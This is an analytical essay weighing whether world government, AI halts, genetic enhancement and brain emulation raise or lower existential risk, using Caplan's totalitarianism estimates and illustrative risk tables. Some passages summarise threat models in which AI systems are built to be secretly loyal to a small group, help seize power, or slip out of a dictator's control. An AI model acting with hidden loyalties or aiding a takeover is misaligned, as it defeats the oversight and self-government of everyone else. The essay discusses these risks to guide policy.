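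A singleton could contain thousands of different societies and enforce only a few rules, such as a ban on war. Bostrom thinks humanity will more likely than not form one eventually. One country might get so far ahead in AI that it could stop the others from catching up, or a terrible war might persuade countries to unite, much as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

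### What one authority could prevent

Any singleton could solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. It could end arms races by forbidding the weapons and inspecting every laboratory. It could also restrain competition that might lead employers to strip emulated workers of everything that made their lives worth living. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) gives another reason for strong control. Almost every advance that makes technology better at helping people also makes it better at harming them, so if progress continues long enough, one person may be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily.

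Some of these problems may have to be solved before independent groups settle distant star systems. Governments today can all reach one another, but a message to such a settlement could take centuries to arrive, and an inspector far longer. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry the most distant settlements out of contact for good, after which no agreement could bind all of humanity. Bostrom cites a model by Hanson in which rival colonists race outwards and burn up resources that everyone could have shared. Rules against this would have to be in force before the colonists left.

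### Why earlier tyrannies ended

A badly governed country does limited damage while other countries exist. Its people can emigrate, its reformers can copy a neighbour, and a stronger state may eventually overtake or invade it. Bostrom points out that none of this would help against a bad singleton, because no independent country would remain outside it.

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian regime could last. Totalitarian governments try to remake human nature by force, and Caplan puts the civilian deaths at about 20 million in the Soviet Union, 25 million under the Nazis and 65 million in Mao's China. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the terror. Khrushchev released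 most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev as leader. His reforms got out of control, and the country broke up in 1991.

Both communist regimes were secure while millions of their people starved, and they reformed when conditions were comparatively good, so hardship doesn't explain these changes. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for it. They had lost faith partly because they could see that freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can keep its officials from seeing this by closing its borders, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it learns nothing from abroad and falls behind its rivals.

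A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better system to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without risk of conquest. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states would also be fairly stable, since each would only have to keep up with other stagnant ones.

The evidence for this is thin. Caplan himself says the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. Harsh regimes have also fallen without a strong foreign rival. The Qin dynasty united China in 221 BC, and rebellions destroyed it about fifteen years later. A world tyranny would have no foreign rivals, but it would still have to prevent revolts and quarrels among its generals.

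### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also described how his estimate would change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
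| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

These figures are one economist's judgement, which he offered to make disagreement more precise. They imply that he put the chance of a world government at about one in five at most, because a higher chance multiplied by 25% would exceed his total of 5%.

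The 25% figure may also overstate the danger of uniting by consent, because it includes any future in which a tyrant unites the world by conquest. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, because news of a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology would spread too fast for one country to subdue the rest. He worried that a democratic world government could decay once no free country remained outside it.

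He said in a post for Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over this. A 5% risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 0.5% a century, which is serious for humanity's future but hardly affects anyone's personal safety.

### What could make tyranny permanent

Better surveillance would make dissent easier to find, but Caplan doubts it would make a totalitarian regime last longer, because ordinary police could already keep the public afraid. The real danger to such a regime was a secret sceptic who rose to the top of the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify such sceptics, and drugs might make everyone more docile. If medicine could keep rulers alive indefinitely, the regime would rarely have to choose a successor. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition.

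Surveillance matters more when machines can act on its findings. Bostrom has imagined everybody wearing cameras and microphones around the neck while AI looks for suspicious behaviour and officers stand ready to intervene. He calculated that this would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He had warned in 2013 that this kind of monitoring would create serious existential risks of its own without adequate safeguards.

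Rulers have also always needed people to carry out their orders. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig held back from attacking tens of thousands of protesters, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Armed robots under a ruler's control would attack if ordered to, and a police force made up of copies of one loyal emulated person might too.

Brain interfaces could go further by detecting disloyal thoughts and punishing them. Existing technology is a long way from this. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues used a brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers heard or imagined. Each volunteer had to spend about 16 hours in the scanner to train the software, which barely worked on anyone else, and volunteers could defeat it by thinking about something different. Controlling behaviour directly has worked better in animals. In 2002, Sanjiv Talwar and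 colleagues steered rats through obstacle courses by stimulating their brains, using a pleasurable signal to reward correct turns.

If Caplan is right that the threat to a regime comes from inside the ruling party, it might be enough to implant such devices in a few thousand officials and guards rather than billions of people. Requiring an implant for promotion would keep most sceptics out even if the device read thoughts poorly.

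### AI, lock-in and seizures of power

*What is lock-in?* collects several definitions of the term, including one by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which values are locked in when an AI singleton holds them and they do not change over time. Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman explained in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) how this might work. An institution could store an exact description of its aims, or AI systems that understood them, in many places. If the AI systems running the institution began to drift from those aims, other systems could compare them with the stored originals and correct them. A local disaster would not destroy every copy, and death would not force a change of leader.

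Finnveden and colleagues concluded that AI as capable as people could make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would need unrivalled economic and military power, and AI that reliably did what its makers intended. A dictator whose AI was unreliable might lose power to it. The same methods could preserve a constitution that guaranteed elections and free speech, although they would preserve its mistakes too.

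AI might also help someone take power in the first place. A coup has usually required soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could replace them. A head of state could use military AI systems that obey only him to seize the government. A company's staff could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them and that others later rely on. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out a takeover. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines an economic route, in which human-level AI concentrates the world's wealth so severely that democratic institutions break down.

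Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the strongest systems. These precautions would matter even more in a single international AI project. Merging all the leading developers would end the race between them, but it would also remove the rivals who might have stopped the project's leaders from taking over. If AI progress within one project became fast enough, Caplan's confidence that nobody could monopolise a breakthrough would no longer be justified.

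### Whether global policing would make people safer

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a world government with universal surveillance would increase existential risk, even if technology will one day produce the kind of devastating, easy-to-make weapon that Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes.

Tabarrok's main reason is that a world government could prevent disasters only while it stayed in power. It would therefore have grounds to crush its opponents, blame minorities for its failures, and suppress any invention that might give others power. It would also keep nuclear weapons and build strong AI for its own use. It might not use its power to make people safer, just as almost every country pays farm subsidies that economists have known for centuries are wasteful, because a small, politically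 active group benefits. Tabarrok would rely instead on rapid research by many independent people, who might protect everyone from an engineered disease with cheap vaccines or masks.

Several readers replied that Tabarrok had exaggerated Bostrom's position. Bostrom offers the hypothesis as one reason for surveillance and global governance, and says the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Tabarrok admitted to some sloppy wording, but pointed out that Bostrom does say a general defence against such inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. Both descriptions are accurate, since Bostrom leaves open whether such protection would be worth the drawbacks.

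One of these readers also challenged Tabarrok's hope that defences would arrive in time, arguing that even if people discovered a weapon and its antidote on the same day, somebody would need to use the weapon only once, while the antidote might have to reach everyone. Tabarrok replied that by an antidote he meant something cheap and powerful enough to counter the weapon. This definition avoids the objection but doesn't solve the practical problem. Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of reading the virus's genome in January 2020, but the first widely tested vaccines were not ready for general use until December.

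Tabarrok's argument about incentives is stronger, and Caplan's history partly supports it. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and officials in totalitarian states are often afraid to report bad news. A tyranny might therefore fail to notice the dangers that justified its creation. But Caplan also notes that such regimes can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, as Stalin showed by developing nuclear weapons quickly.

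### Federal, limited and temporary designs

A world government could be much weaker than the one Tabarrok fears. In a federal design, the central authority might control only the most dangerous weapons and leave everything else to its members, which would preserve some room to try different policies. If each of ten governments has an 80% chance of adopting the same harmful policy, and they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one avoids it and shows the others a better way. With a single government, the chance of avoiding it would be only 20%. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies for this reason.

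But federal governments tend to gain power over time. The American federal government spent about 3% of national income in the early twentieth century and spends over 20% today. It has not become a tyranny, perhaps partly because voters can remove its officials and citizens can compare it with other countries. Under a world government, voters could still remove officials, but citizens would have no other countries to compare it with.

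An agency responsible for a single technology would be less dangerous than a world government. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2025) suggested Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, as a model for an international AI project. Under Intelsat's temporary agreement of 1964, the United States held about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement that followed in 1973 capped each member's share at 40%. Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes accept a smaller share of control, but controlling satellites never gave anyone the means to rule the world.

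The reader who doubted that antidotes would arrive in time also suggested that unusually strong surveillance might be needed only for certain activities during a dangerous period. Tabarrok replied that nobody has a reliable way to take such powers back. Governments have a mixed record of giving them up. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, nearly seven years after the war ended. Several of the surveillance powers that the US Congress passed in 2001 were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing them until 2020. In both countries, courts and elections put pressure on the government to give up its powers.

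The right to leave would be a stronger safeguard, as long as members kept enough military power to use it. But a member that could leave could also restart an arms race. A union that can't stop its members from leaving isn't fully a singleton, so it would offer less protection against the dangers that justified it.

### When the added tyranny outweighs the protection

Permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, so unification lowers total existential risk if it reduces other existential risks by more percentage points than it adds, on net, to the risk of permanent tyranny. If the net increase in the risk of tyranny is larger, total risk rises.

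That comparison treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. To weigh them, let b be the value that permanent tyranny would destroy, as a multiple of the value that extinction would destroy. If the other risks are all risks of extinction and unification has no further costs, it does more good than harm when:

r > b × t

The table shows the largest addition of tyranny that unification could justify.

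| How bad permanent tyranny would be | b | Limit on t if r is 2 points | Limit on t if r is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as extinction | 0.5 | 4 | 20 |
| As bad as extinction | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Twice as bad | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Ten times as bad | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |

A b above 1 means that people would be so miserable that it would be better if nobody existed. Caplan suspects that an eternity of totalitarianism might be that bad. A stagnant but mild regime might have a b below 1. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction.

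If Caplan's 25% is the effect of unification, t is about 25 points over a thousand years. In 2013, Bostrom described 10% to 20% as a fairly typical estimate of total existential risk this century. If nearly all of the danger comes from a few transitions this century, r can't exceed 20 points even if unification removes every other risk, so permanent unification would raise the total. But if a risk of 10% recurs every century, it adds up to about 65% over a thousand years. Unification would then offset the added risk of tyranny if it halved the other risk to about 5% a century. If tyranny were twice as bad as extinction, unification would have to cut the other risk to below 2% a century. These requirements are somewhat too strict, because Caplan's estimate includes tyrannies that last a thousand years and then fall.

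A temporary union might be a better response to a dangerous transition. If Caplan's 25% risk of tyranny is spread evenly over a thousand years, a union that lasts fifty years carries a risk of only about 1.4%. Suppose this union would halve a 10% risk from the arrival of advanced AI, so that r is 5, but there is a 10% chance that it refuses to dissolve and carries the full 25% risk. Then t is about 3.8, mostly because of the possible refusal. The union would lower existential risk as long as the chance of refusal was below about 15%. If tyranny were twice as bad as extinction, the chance of refusal would have to be below about 5% for the union to do more good than harm.

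## How timing and interaction among the three change their signs

A temporary union meant to guide humanity through the arrival of advanced AI would have to exist before the AI did. Enhancement and emulation, too, can lower only the risks still ahead when they take effect, but all three may do harm much earlier. Whether each raises or lowers existential risk overall can therefore depend on how soon the danger arrives.

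Suppose a research programme immediately raises existential risk by 0.1 percentage points because AI developers use its early results. If advanced AI takes more than 30 years to arrive, the programme finishes in time to lower the risk by 2 points. The programme therefore lowers total risk if the chance of a wait that long is above 5%. If advanced AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does, the chance of waiting over 30 years is about 21%, and the programme lowers total risk by about 0.3 points. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance of waiting that long is only about 4%, and the programme slightly raises total risk.

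### How long each change would take

| Change | When it could have a large effect | Risks it could still reduce | Harm that could come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty restricting advanced AI | A few years to more than a decade | AI, if the treaty comes in time, and later technologies | Careful developers slow down while others don't |
| World government | Unknown, probably decades | Mostly later technologies | War over forming it, then tyranny |
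| Large genetic enhancement | About 2046 to 2076 | AI only if it is late or halted, and later technologies | Rivals and AI developers hurry |
| Human emulation | About 2047 to 2074 | AI only if it is late or halted, and later technologies | Neuromorphic AI |

Trade and travel are missing from the table because they already affect risk in both directions.

Treaties can be quick. The Montreal Protocol took effect less than four years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. But the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force.

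The dates for enhancement depend mainly on how long researchers wait between generations. An August 2026 *FAQ* by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on genetic enhancement, discusses whether AI will arrive too soon for the enhanced children to help, and allows 15 to 20 years for them to grow up. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a working method within 5 or 10 years. Together these estimates give a range of 2046 to 2056. The mid-2060s date given earlier for repeated selection is later because it includes more time to develop the method and counts the children from age 25. Another participant guessed about 50 years, because researchers would want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood before attempting larger changes.

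A method that worked on adults would avoid most of this delay, but Benson-Tilsen expects developing one to take decades too, unless a government funds an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Researchers can learn which genes matter from people already alive, whereas each trial of a new treatment on an adult brain would take months or years and provide data on just one more person.

Enhancement could do harm long before it produced any geniuses. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that AI development can use many moderately clever people in parallel, while AI safety depends more on a few exceptional thinkers. Small gains will probably come first, so enhancement might speed up AI before it did much for safety. AI companies might also hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or restrain them. *HIA and X-risk part 1* raises the hope that they would slow down instead, because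 the prospect of millions of geniuses curing diseases would weaken the usual argument for building advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that this effect is probably not very large, because many developers want money, power or status.

### Fast and slow forecasts

The 2026 memo on emulation gives a short timeline, in which AI probably matches people at most intellectual work between 2031 and 2036. The participant who guessed 50 years for enhancement expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years later.

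Surveys have produced later dates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their combined forecast, a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060, so these forecasts can shift by more than a decade in a single year.

Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody should put the chance of advanced AI within 15 years above about 80%. He argues that today's systems get most of their abilities by imitating human work, and that they need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. A reader replied in the discussion of the *FAQ* that current models can already produce strong technical results, and that models in 2031 could probably learn to set their own training tasks, but that it might take many years before such a system could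 improve itself quickly. Benson-Tilsen's argument is a reason to doubt a precise early date, but it doesn't show that AI will be late.

If the fast view is right, coordination is the most useful of the three because only it could change much before AI arrives. Large genetic enhancement would then be "almost totally useless" by Benson-Tilsen's own account, unless governments halt AI. Emulation would also come too late, but its research would have less time to help AI developers.

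If AI arrives in the 2060s or later, enhancement might do as much good as coordination. Emulation would become the hardest to judge, since it could arrive before AI but its research would have decades to contribute to AI development. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2045. Governments have had time to get used to AI, which might make coordination easier. But China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, which might make it harder, because close rivals take the fewest precautions in the race model.

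### Halting AI to make people smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence. They think a superintelligent AI that reliably does what people want is possible, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely sounds good, like alchemists who sincerely believed they had learned to make gold. They argue that asking an AI to solve the problem wouldn't help, because an AI clever enough to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.

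People somewhat more able than Einstein might notice their own mistakes before an experiment exposed them, and they would start with ordinary human motives. But Yudkowsky and Soares insist that this plan cannot run alongside AI development, because solving the problem would take many enhanced researchers years or decades, and they would lose a race against companies that ignored it. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure that the plan would work and present it as one option among several. They also accept that people might reasonably fear a power grab, and recommend enhancing visibly altruistic people slowly, within a well-designed institution.

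In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people with an IQ of 205, which is seven standard deviations above average and would naturally occur in about one in a trillion people. His example of a strong genetic method adds 50 points, so it would reach that target only in children who would otherwise have had an IQ of about 155.

He also argues that a pause is wasted unless somebody is working on a way to end it safely. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) estimates the value of such work by multiplying the number of years saved by the yearly chance of ruin in that period. For example, suppose enhanced people would make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving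 each year, the chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50 is about 5%. At 10% a year, that chance falls to about 1%.

Those figures are the reductions in risk only if AI would otherwise certainly be fatal and enhanced people would certainly prevent the disaster. If enhanced people would lower the risk from AI by only 10 percentage points, the reductions shrink to about 0.5 and 0.1 points.

### Doubts about the plan

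Some critics doubt that the danger justifies a halt. Lawfare's review says Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard it is to give AI safe aims, whether an AI with bad aims could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

A halt would also be hard to negotiate. Nuclear powers agreed to limit their arsenals after they had built them, whereas under this plan countries would have to give up a powerful technology before anyone has it. A smaller agreement might come first. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* argues that even a limited measure could give governments years to set up an enforced global pause, but that the delay would be decisive only if they used it to do so.

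Others doubt that enhancement would be quick or safe enough. A commenter on *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's 2026 appeal for funding, would rather work directly on safe AI and then let it develop enhancement. A critic of the *FAQ* objects that genetic variants which look harmless separately may interact badly when a child inherits many at once, and that researchers would need decades to find out whether they do. This objection is serious for a gain of 50 points or more. Testing could also lengthen the halt, because the safest test is to wait for the first children to grow up.

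Critics also disagree about what enhanced people would do. One participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* concluded that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence, because millions of people have an IQ above 145 but almost none of them work on the danger from AI. The comparison is incomplete, because hardly anyone of ordinary ability works on the problem either. A better test would be whether the share is higher among very able people, and whether it grows when jobs are available.

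Another objection is political. The critic of the *FAQ* worries about repeating the history of eugenics, in which well-meaning people made exaggerated claims that appealed to prejudice. Benson-Tilsen answers that he wants parents to choose, not governments. But even if he is right, an unpopular enhancement programme could drive some supporters away from the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares try to keep them by inviting people who oppose enhancement to support the halt anyway.

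### What the plan might be worth

Suppose governments have a 10% chance of agreeing to a halt and maintaining it for 40 years, and large enhancement has a 40% chance of having produced adult researchers by then. If those researchers would lower the risk from AI by 10 percentage points, the plan lowers existential risk by 0.10 × 0.40 × 10, or 0.4 percentage points.

Without a halt, enhancement can help only if AI takes more than 40 years anyway. The next table applies the same figures to the other 90% of cases. Its last column shows the result if, without a halt, competition draws enhanced people into building AI, so that they raise the risk by 10 points instead of lowering it. All these figures are invented.

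| Yearly chance that AI arrives | Chance it takes over 40 years without a halt | Gain from halt cases | Gain from other cases | Total if enhanced people do harm without a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points | 1.2 points worse |
| 5% | 13% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.1 points worse |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.4 points | 0.05 points | 0.35 points better |

Enhancement could do the most good if AI develops slowly, but whether it would lower risk overall is also least certain then, because enhanced people would have time to join the race. If AI develops fast, they would matter almost only after a halt, when there is less of a race to join. Someone who expects AI soon could therefore consistently expect little benefit from enhancement and still be fairly confident that it would lower risk overall. The calculation leaves out any harm before the enhanced children grow up,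 which could reverse the result if it exceeded a few tenths of a point.

### How long to wait

Other dangers continue during a long halt. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares a constant yearly background risk, h, with a risk from AI that falls the longer people wait. In the model, the best time to launch is when waiting another year would add as much background risk as it would remove from the risk of AI. This happens when the risk from AI has fallen to h/(h + k), where k is the rate at which it falls. The table assumes that the risk from AI starts at 20%, and its first row uses the source's example rates.

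| Background risk each year | Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Risk from AI at launch | Best length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 10% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.7% | 71 years |

In the first row, ordinary researchers would have removed most of the danger by the time the first enhanced children were adults. In the second, the halt would end before those children were born or while they were still toddlers. Waiting for enhancement makes the most sense in the third row, where ordinary researchers make slow progress and the world is fairly safe in the meantime. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen believe progress would be slow, but many AI researchers disagree.

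### How the three affect each other

Coordination and enhancement seem to reinforce each other most. A halt would give enhanced children time to grow up, and *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another supplement to the 2025 book, suggests that smarter people could design better treaties and institutions. But this help would come decades after governments needed the first treaty, so people with today's abilities would have to negotiate and maintain it.

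Enhancement could also undermine the halt. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes large training runs, which need data centres that inspectors can find, from theoretical research that a few people can do on ordinary computers. A halt would mainly stop the large training runs. Enhancement would speed up the theoretical research most, because that research depends more on difficult ideas. Somebody might eventually find a way to build advanced AI without a data centre, so monitoring would have to get stronger as people got smarter.

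Emulation also needs a halt to AI development, but the usual way to enforce one, restricting advanced AI chips, would hinder emulation. An emulation that could learn would require about 20,000 such chips, by the memo's estimate. A treaty would therefore have to exempt emulation, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used the exempt machines for AI. Emulated people might later serve as trusted inspectors, but they might also give one country so many engineers and soldiers that its rivals abandoned the treaty.

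Enhancement and emulation are a more dangerous combination. Enhanced neuroscientists would bring emulation closer, but they would also make more discoveries that AI developers could use. Benson-Tilsen considers emulation riskier than biological enhancement, partly because an emulated mind could grow larger than a skull allows. A country that wanted enhanced researchers to make AI safe would therefore have good reason to keep many of them from working on emulation.

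AI might eventually provide all three changes. Narrow AI tools could speed up the biology needed for enhancement, although they couldn't make children grow up faster. A safe superintelligence could do much more, and Bostrom suggests it could help countries avoid war. If it arrived first, there would be much less need to have developed enhancement or emulation beforehand. An unsafe one might leave nobody to use them. So the main reason to hurry enhancement or emulation is to make the arrival of AI safer. If a programme can't finish in time to do that, its early harms are justified only if it reduces other dangers enough.

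### Which order looks safest

Bostrom said in 2014 that humanity might want more coordination and insight before it acquires certain powerful technologies. This suggests starting with limited agreements on reporting incidents, testing AI and checking each other's precautions. If these work, governments could add a temporary halt that they must periodically renew. During the halt, ordinary researchers would continue to work on AI safety while others developed enhancement slowly and made it widely available. Superintelligent AI would come next, once the risk was low enough, and then human emulation. None of these steps would require a world government.

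This order assumes that the halt covers every serious competitor, that its enforcers don't become tyrants, and that other risks stay low while it lasts. It also assumes that enhanced people would improve safety more than they sped up theoretical AI research. If that last assumption is wrong, the halt may still be worthwhile, but enhancement should wait until after AI. If ordinary researchers can make AI safe within ten years, waiting for a new generation would only add background risk. If reliable emulation proved possible without giving AI developers much help, the case for putting it before superintelligent AI would be stronger, provided the halt lasted long enough.

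The halt would also have to end, because a permanent one could cause what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. Requiring governments to renew it every few years would reduce this danger, but each renewal would also let a country leave if it thought it could win the race.
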